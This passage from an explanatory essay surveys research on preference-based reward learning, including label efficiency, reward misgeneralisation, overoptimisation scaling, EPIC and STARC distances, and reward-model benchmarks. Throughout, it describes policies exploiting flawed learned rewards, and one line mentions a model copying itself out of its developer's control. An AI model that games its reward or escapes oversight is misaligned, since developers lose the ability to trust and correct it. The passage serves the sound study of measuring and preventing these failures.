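Adding labels helped unevenly. In the feeding task, success rose from 6% to 60%, still far from 99%. In the reaching task, success rose slightly while the return fell sharply, and the scratching robot almost never succeeded. One reason may be that Tien and colleagues added labels by labelling every possible pair among 40, 120 or 324 recordings, so the largest set had 67 times as many labels as the smallest but only about eight times as many recordings. The recordings also all came from the same source, an expert with random movements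 mixed in, so comparing them more thoroughly adds little information about cases where the spoon is behind the head.

Tien and colleagues also found that irrelevant information is one factor that makes the problem worse. The reaching robot's reward model received the arm's joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Removing these features greatly improved the policy, and performance got worse almost in proportion to how many of them remained. This remedy did not help with feeding, because the reward model needed the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

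Mistakes in the labels also matter. Tien and colleagues tried imperfect teachers based on those in B-Pref, including one that chooses probabilistically and one that gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. The reward models' accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. More labels from the probabilistic teacher seemed to make the policies worse, although random mistakes would be expected to average out as labels accumulate. The share of wrong labels was almost the same in both sets, at 2.7% and 2.9%. The reward models still fitted the labelled behaviour well. In the feeding task, the model trained on noisy labels was even closer to the true reward on that behaviour, as measured by EPIC distance, but it was further from the true reward on behaviour that the policy discovered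 later.

The last factor is missing information. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model couldn't observe the food. Success fell from 97% with full information to 4%, as the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spill the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward without seeing the food still succeeded 99% of the time, so the task was feasible without that information. The 97% is also well above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that results on this task depend heavily on details of the set-up. Even so, more labels, or more careful ones, can't make up for information the reward model can't observe.

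These labels covered only old recordings, whereas the usual training loop collects labels on the policy's new behaviour. Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of that loop. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten runs of the latest policy with one another and with the old recordings, then updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's accuracy stayed very high, but the policies still performed poorly. They also tried using another network to detect behaviour unlike the labelled recordings and penalising the policy for it. This didn't help, apparently because the policy learned to exploit that network too.

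These results show that a learned reward can score above 95% on held-out comparisons while the policy trained on it almost never succeeds. They don't show that collecting labels during training always fails. Christiano and colleagues' loop worked on many tasks, and Tien and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that exhibit the problem.

### When the data contain a few counterexamples

More labels are more likely to help when some of the recordings contradict the wrong goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small gridworld tasks to study this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with still water, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. A policy can then collect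 that reward by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of training levels but can have a different one in the test.

These features sometimes vary separately in the training data, unlike the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, tries to learn as much as possible from such cases. It estimates the uncertainty in its reward model's weights and picks the recording whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most. The judge then compares this recording with a few others to find its place in a ranked list, which implies a label for every pair on the list. All methods had the same number of judgements, 300 on four tasks and 600 on the two harder ones. The table shows the average true return over five runs and the probability of seeing so large an advantage for IMPEC over random pairs by chance.

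| Task | Random pairs | Pairs chosen for information | IMPEC | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty grid | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Water, obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Water, lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal position changes | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Picking up a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The averages mostly reflect how often each method learned the wrong goal. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice, while random pairs and informative pairs chosen without ranking each failed six times. That difference could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong, which seems right. They also used fairly clean labels, and a wrong label could do more damage in IMPEC because it can put a recording in the wrong place on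 the list and produce many more wrong labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether random pairs would match IMPEC if given more labels. With 900 labels, some runs still learned the wrong goal. With 1,500, the results were as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues call this ten times the data, but they count only the 150 pairs IMPEC started with, not the 150 further judgements it used for ranking. IMPEC used 300 judgements in total, so random pairs needed five times as many.

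Here label efficiency and learning the right goal seem to go together. A few recordings distinguish still water from the real goal. Random sampling eventually finds enough of them, and a better method finds enough sooner.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a case where the labels did not distinguish the true reward from a wrong one. In a gridworld where the agent has to water tomatoes, the true reward function gives a reward only for the first visit to each plant. After 1,800 labels, a standard method that learned its reward from scratch rewarded the agent every time it entered a cell with a tomato plant, so the agent stayed in one such cell. In many of the labelled pairs, the run that visited more tomato cells was also the better one. The method needed a comparison between visiting many plants and visiting one plant many times.

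### How much more labels help language models

For language models, there is good evidence that more labels make a reward model safer to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

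The paper also gives a formula for over-optimisation. One simple way to optimise against a reward model is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

gold score = d · (α − β · d)

where α measures how useful the reward model is at first and β measures how quickly optimisation starts to do harm. The score peaks at d = α / 2β, with a height of α² / 4β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.20. The peak is 1.25, reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. If more labels reduced β to 0.16, the peak would rise to 1.56 and move to about 47,000 answers. Better data therefore raise the best achievable score and allow more optimisation before it starts to fall.

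The 2022 paper found no equally neat rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one for the peak in September 2026. In its simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, and the most that any policy can gain over the starting policy is

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is typically around σ√(2 ln N) above average, so gains grow very slowly as labels are added. If K is small, extra labels don't raise the limit.

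The experiments fit this pattern well. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models were trained on them. The best gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, even when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels in the largest set. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve.

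If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise it by less than 4%, and a 10% rise would take about 69,000 labels. A method that improved the peak score by 10% could therefore be reported as a nearly sevenfold saving in labels, which is another reason to be wary of large multiples.

The formula accounts for unfamiliar prompts through p. With 10,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, it limits the gain to about 4.5σ. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to the new prompt, the limit is about 2.5σ. But p is a theoretical quantity, and the experiments didn't vary it. The test prompts were new but came from the same collection as the training prompts. The experiments also selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and used no human labels. The theory assumes that the program chooses pairs without knowing their rewards,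 so it doesn't show how much active selection could help.

### Coverage and caution

A policy that trusts the learned reward can fall short however many labels it has, as Zhu and colleagues proved, whereas a cautious policy keeps improving. For rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, and provided that the labels cover good behaviour, the cautious policy's shortfall shrinks as

√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

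where n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many labels halve the shortfall.

Maximising the learned reward can fail when some options are rarely compared. Suppose a bad option appears in only one comparison, however large the dataset, and that comparison is with the best option, whose true reward is 1 higher. A Bradley–Terry judge will prefer the bad option 27% of the time. When that happens, the only evidence about the bad option is favourable, and the reward model may give it the highest score. A policy that maximises the learned reward will then choose it every time. Thousands of labels on other options won't correct the error, but a cautious policy would avoid an option with so little evidence behind it.

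In language-model training, the KL penalty is supposed to provide this caution, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In the 2022 scaling study, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It worked much like stopping training early, although the paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. Tien and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar behaviour didn't fix the problem in their robots either. Caution may need to target the answers on which the reward model is most uncertain, which a general limit on how far the policy moves doesn't do.

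### The same labels, two reward models

Two methods trained on the same labels can also differ in how well they generalise. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared a standard explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward. They trained both on one of three preference datasets, using language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, and tested them on that dataset and five others.

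The explicit model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in 95% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

Datasets can also differ because different people labelled them, so Lin and colleagues ran more controlled tests. In one, the models learned from comparisons of Reddit summaries and then judged summaries of news articles rated by the same labellers. In another, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the answers. The explicit model did better in both, so disagreement between labellers can't be the whole explanation.

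The gap also affected further training. Lin and colleagues gave a small DPO-trained model two more rounds of training, using one of the two reward models to label its new answers. On a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, its win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Both reward models had learned from the same labels, and a developer who compared them only on data similar to their training data would have had little reason to prefer either.

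Razin and colleagues' 2025 experiments qualify this result. The implicit reward did worse than the other reward model on reworded and translated answers, but not on mathematics or code. Which of two reward models generalises better can therefore depend on the kind of unfamiliar data, so a test on one kind may not predict the result on another.

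## Can accuracy outside the training data be measured?

Critics of label counts need a better measure to replace them. Such a measure looks easy to get in simulation, because the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training another policy. Language models usually have no true reward to compare against, so researchers rely on collections of answers whose quality somebody has already judged.

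### Why raw differences between rewards mislead

Scoring the same steps of behaviour with two rewards and averaging the differences can give a misleading comparison. Rewards with very different numbers can lead to identical behaviour. For example, if a designer doubles every reward, every policy's return doubles and the best policy is still the best. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that when all the numbers are tiny, a reward and its exact opposite differ by almost nothing, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

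Potential shaping is another change that makes no difference to the best behaviour. The designer assigns a number Φ to every situation, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′:

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is height on a hill, for example, a robot earns a bonus as it climbs and loses it on the way down. Over a long run the bonuses and charges cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the robot started, which no policy can change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore count two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and by multiplication by a positive number.

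A world with two squares, a floor and a goal, is enough to show the problem. At each step the agent can stay or move, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for ending a step on the goal. The shaped reward doubles this and adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 4 on the goal. A third reward, which is wrong, gives 1 for every move.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward for moving |
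|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor to goal | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Goal to floor | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Stay on the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward differs from the true one by 2 on average, and the reward for moving by only 0.5. Yet an agent trained on the shaped reward correctly goes to the goal and stays there, while an agent trained on the reward for moving hops back and forth forever.

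### How EPIC compares rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore these harmless differences. The experimenter first chooses a coverage distribution, which sets the steps on which to compare the rewards and how much weight each step gets. EPIC then converts each reward to a standard form, a process called canonicalisation:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′) ]

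Here a is the action taken, S and S′ are random situations, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The extra terms remove any shaping. If a potential raises the reward for entering the goal, it also lowers the average reward for steps that start there. The formula adds these two effects, which cancel.

In the example, the shaped reward averages 2 for steps that start on the floor, −2 for steps that start on the goal, and 0 overall. The step from floor to goal therefore becomes 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0, which is 1. The other steps work the same way:

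| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the floor | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Floor to goal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goal to floor | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Stay on the goal | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The shaped reward is now exactly twice the true one. To remove the remaining difference in scale, EPIC takes the Pearson distance between the standard forms:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

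where ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The shaped reward has a correlation of 1 with the true reward, so its distance is 0. The reward for moving has a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71. A reward that was the exact opposite of the true one would have a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues use another small example to criticise scores based on policies. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst option. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, learned rewards of 2, 0 and 1, and equal weight on every step, the EPIC distance is 0.5, so EPIC detects an error that the policy's score misses. They conclude that policy-based scores don't guarantee that the learned reward is faithful to the true one, but they still recommend reporting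 these scores alongside EPIC.

### What a small distance guarantees

A small EPIC distance limits regret, which is how much true return someone loses by using the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the steps the two policies take. If either policy takes some step five times as often as it appears in that distribution, K must be at least 5. If either policy takes a step that the distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

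The bound holds even in untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes the steps the policies would make there. In practice it is very loose, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the bound multiplies the distance by 1,600 before accounting for K and the size of the reward. It is useful mainly as proof that the loss goes to zero as the distance does.

Gleave and colleagues also tested how well the distance predicts policy performance. They learned several rewards in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They then trained new policies on each reward, in that maze and in one with the wall moved. Two of the rewards came from AIRL, a method that infers a reward from expert demonstrations. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, then the true return of the new policies. Returns closer to zero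 are better.

| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert's movement | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, situations only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
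| AIRL, situations and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, small distances went with good policies in both mazes and large distances with bad ones. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as any in the table. AIRL would therefore have scored as well as preference learning on a benchmark that tested only those policies. However, the distance did not separate good rewards from slightly better ones, and four learned rewards on one task is a small sample.

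Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to defeat their own measure, EPIC. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks almost perfect under either of those distributions. The mixture of the two exposes the error, and so does training a new policy on Mirage, because the policy learns to go to the overrated spot. EPIC checks steps chosen in advance, whereas training leads the policy to places where the reward is too high. The two tests therefore catch different mistakes, and there is a good case for running both.

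### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, argue that EPIC's guarantee has two weaknesses. First, it measures regret relative to the size of the reward rather than the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. If a reward contains huge shaping bonuses that cancel out, that gap might be only 1. A loss of 0.9 would then be nearly all of the possible loss, but it would look tiny relative to the size of the reward. Second, EPIC can assign a distance above zero to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

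Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance puts both rewards into a standard form, divides each by its size and measures how far apart the results are. The main change from EPIC is that the standard form also removes differences that average out. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability. A reward of 2 for left and 0 for right has the same average as a reward of 1 for both, so swapping one for the other changes no policy's expected return. STARC therefore treats the two rewards as the same, whereas EPIC doesn't use these probabilities and treats them as different.

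For each environment there are two positive constants, L and U, such that

L · range · d ≤ worst-case loss ≤ U · range · d

where d is the STARC distance and the range is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. The worst-case loss is the most true return anyone could lose by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as the old one. If L were 0.5 and U were 2, a distance of 0.1 would mean a worst-case loss of between 5% and 20% of the range. EPIC has no lower bound of this kind, so a large EPIC distance may be a false alarm. The STARC bounds also cover every pair of policies, which is useful because real training seldom finds the best one. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

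"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compared reward distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The STARC distance most similar to EPIC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, STARC distances put five rewards in the expected order, but noise inflated the estimates. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9 instead of 0, on a scale that ends at 2. Researchers could still use such estimates to rank rewards, but not to work out how much a policy might lose.

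STARC also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so the experimenter has to be able to sample from the environment of interest. Testing whether the cheetah's learned reward would work on a hill requires simulating the hill. With EPIC, the experimenter instead has to guess which steps might matter on hills and include them in the coverage distribution. Both methods therefore require someone to anticipate the unfamiliar situation.

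Computing either distance also requires the true reward, which is available in simulation. Gleave and colleagues computed a rough estimate of EPIC on a simple task in 17 seconds. Robotics papers could add such a distance to their results tables with very little extra computation and no additional labels from the simulated teacher.

When there is no true reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with one another and looking for clusters, reasoning that a reward several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Such agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a shortcut, as the CoinRun agents did when they all learned to run to the right.

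### Reward-model benchmarks for language models

Developers of language models mostly test a reward model by checking whether it gives the highest score to an answer already known to be best. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right. Guessing at random gives 25%.

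About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that had not been published before. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts against 20 common evaluations for overlap, so a reward model can't do well by having seen the questions. The way they established the right answer depends on the subject:

- For factual questions, two language models judged each answer independently, and an answer counted as accurate or inaccurate only if they agreed.
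- For instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checked the text.
- For mathematics, the team took a majority vote among generated answers and then checked every item by hand.
- For general requests, a language model slightly rewrote the prompt, and answers to the rewritten version served as the wrong, off-topic ones.

Another 102 prompts, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, each have several right answers. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets a better result if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The aim is that training on its scores wouldn't push a policy towards always saying "red".

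Many of these prompts will be unfamiliar to any given reward model, so the benchmark tests accuracy outside the training data. But most of the prompts come from ordinary use, and none resemble the cases critics worry about most, such as a persuasive argument for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control.

Developers may also tune their models to a benchmark. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two versions agreed more closely for reward models that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves than for other developers' models. The researchers see this as a possible sign that those developers had optimised for the original version.

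### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

The answer depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues first used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model on seven standard tests. The benchmark score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, had found a similar relationship on coding and mathematics.

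Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using that reward model directly.

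Critics of label efficiency should be careful with this result, because it relies on the practice they object to, which is judging reward models by how well the resulting policies do on standard tests. A reward model could accurately score responses to rare, high-stakes requests without improving any policy's mathematics score. A weak link between benchmark scores and policy results therefore means that developers can't use the benchmark to forecast training, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures the reward badly.

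### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores, because the policy learns from how much better one of its answers scores than another. If the answers it usually writes all get nearly the same score, it has almost nothing to learn from.

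The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is how widely the scores are spread over the answers the current policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second model's variance is 1,600 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

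(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so, other things being equal, this lower limit on training time is about 12 times as long for the first model. Multiplying all its scores by 40 would help, but only if it isn't already using the rest of its scale for answers the policy never writes, such as gibberish.

In a simplified setting, a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. Which of two reward models is better for training can depend on the policy, since the same reward may separate one policy's answers clearly and another's hardly at all. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't be right for every developer.

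To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of six reward models, using a seventh, high-quality one as the true reward. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and −0.507 with accuracy on answers from an existing dataset. One of the six was a perfectly accurate reward whose variance the researchers had deliberately reduced, and with so few models it had a large effect, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940.

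For the first couple of passes, some of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy began to exploit errors. Accuracy therefore matters more the harder a developer optimises. Accuracy alone is also enough for picking the best of several answers, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy correlates strongly with performance when picking answers but weakly with performance in training.

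### Right for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write an explanation before giving a verdict, and this explanation can be checked too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. The better of two replies is the sympathetic one, but a reward model might choose it because it has bullet points, and an ordinary benchmark would mark that as correct. As in the coin problem, both features favour the same reply, but here the explanation gives a clue to which one the model is relying on.

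Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if the explanation also matches a reference explanation:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons)

On the HelpSteer3 dataset, two reward models had almost the same accuracy, 74.1% for Qwen3-14B and 74.7% for RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B gave the wrong reasons for 40.0% of its correct answers and RRM-32B for 59.0%, so their fidelity scores were 44.5% and 30.6%. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but on standard tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

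They report that accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.366 with the trained policy's average test score, compared with 0.947 for the fidelity score. The gap is similar on two other datasets. But these figures appear to rest on just seven reward models, and RRM-32B has a large effect on them. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, a much smaller gap.

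The judging also depends heavily on one AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other explanations matched them. For two of the three datasets, Lai and colleagues gave it the correct verdict and asked it to justify that verdict. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators, but the comparison covered only 53 cases. Gemini-3-Pro also had the lowest share of wrong reasons of any model tested, which is hard to interpret because it was judging its own explanations. A written explanation also may not reflect what led to the verdict. A reward model trained to score high on fidelity could learn to write convincing reasons while still choosing the reply with bullet points.

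So far, training on explanations seems to help. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model to get verdicts right, its accuracy rose to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they required the right reasons as well, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with the wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. The policies trained on these two reward models averaged 59.4 and 61.7 on the tests, compared with 59.1 for the untrained version.

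### A test of individual preferences

Reward models usually learn what people in general like, so one person's preferences fall outside what they were trained on. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on such preferences with 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, a language model wrote one answer to meet a specific user's known needs and the other to avoid meeting them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality. The best reward model chose correctly at most 76% of the time in any subject area, while a model that could see the user's needs was right at least 97% of the time.

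Ma and colleagues' benchmark predicts policy results better than earlier personalised benchmarks, as they say, but still poorly. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.257 for picking the best of 16 answers and 0.371 for PPO. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.371 about half the time. The least accurate model produced the second-best answers in both tests. They calculate narrow margins of error for each model's accuracy from about a thousand pairs per subject, but more pairs can't make up for having so few models.

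The number of models behind each correlation varies enormously:

| Study | Measure | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | PPO | 17 | Flat between scores of 49.8 and 68.5 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on an existing dataset | Reinforcement learning | 6 | −0.507 |
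| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Reinforcement learning | 6 | 0.834 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | PPO | Apparently 7 | 0.366 |
| Lai and colleagues | Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | PPO | Apparently 7 | 0.947 |
| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench accuracy | Best of 16 | 6 | 0.257 (ranks) |
| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench accuracy | PPO | 6 | 0.371 (ranks) |

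Only the result for picking the best of 16 answers comes from a large sample. The high correlations for reward variance and fidelity are promising, but other groups need to test them on many more reward models before developers rely on them.

### The cost of test labels

No single measure covers everything critics want to know. The next table compares the main ones, including the retraining test and the number of labels needed to reach a target on a shifted test set.

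| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's return for a fixed number of labels | True reward; a full training run | Whether the policy does the task | Wrong rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training | Give the policy more practice, or pick tasks that need little reward |
| Accuracy on held-back comparisons | More labels from the same source | Poor fit to the labellers' choices | Gaps and biases that the training labels share | Learn the labellers' quirks |
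| Retraining test | True reward; several new training runs | Rewards that worked only alongside the original policy | Errors that the test environment never exposes | Stop the new training before the policy finds the errors |
| Labels needed to reach a target under shift | Trusted labels from the new setting | Shortcuts that fail in that setting | Failures in other settings | Choose the target after seeing the results |
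| EPIC | True reward; a coverage distribution | Wrong rewards, even behind good policies | Errors where coverage is thin | Choose a narrow distribution |
| STARC | True reward; samples from the test environment | Rewards that could cause large losses there | Problems in other environments | Choose an easy environment |
| Reward-model benchmark | Prompts with verified answers | Weak judgement in the subjects covered | How well the reward suits a given policy | Tune the reward model to the benchmark |
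| Fidelity score | Reference explanations; a strong judge | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons | Stated reasons that didn't lead to the verdict | Learn to write explanations the judge likes |
| Reward variance | Answers from the policy, but no labels | Rewards too flat to learn from | Whether the reward is right | Exaggerate the gaps between answers |

Reward variance is the only measure in the table that needs neither a true reward nor trusted judgements, but it can't show whether a reward is right. For language models, testing a reward on unfamiliar cases therefore requires collecting labels for those cases. These labels tend to be the most expensive, because ordinary labellers may not be able to judge the cases.

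Even fairly ordinary test sets take a lot of work. For Personalized RewardBench, five people rated 5,660 answers on four criteria each, for a total of 22,640 ratings. They sent 156 of the 2,830 pairs back for rewriting in the first round and 26 in the second. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and discarded more than a third. Lai and colleagues would have preferred human explanations but found that few datasets have them, so they used Gemini-3-Pro.

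Testing takes much more time on harder material. To measure an accuracy of around 80% to within 3 percentage points, a tester needs about 680 labels. If each label takes an expert half an hour, as finding a subtle security hole might, that is 340 hours for one kind of situation. Ten kinds would take 3,400 hours, more than three times the 1,000 expert hours in the earlier training budget example. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take nine times as many labels.

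Sharing a test set spreads the cost. Gleave and colleagues suggest paying once for enough trusted judgements to build a stand-in for the true reward, then comparing every learned reward with the stand-in. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality:

distance from learned to true ≤ distance from learned to stand-in + distance from stand-in to true

If a stand-in for the true reward is within 0.05 of it, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. A hundred research groups could use the same stand-in and split the work of building it. But establishing the 0.05 bound takes trusted labels across all the situations the test is meant to cover. A stand-in learned from too few labels will have blind spots, and a learned reward that shares them will still get an excellent score.

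A shared test also becomes less informative once developers tune their models to it, as they may have done with the original RewardBench, and someone then has to pay for new labels. Critics who want to test rewards on unfamiliar cases therefore have their own reason to care about label efficiency, because a method that learns more from each expert judgement would make their tests cheaper to build and replace.
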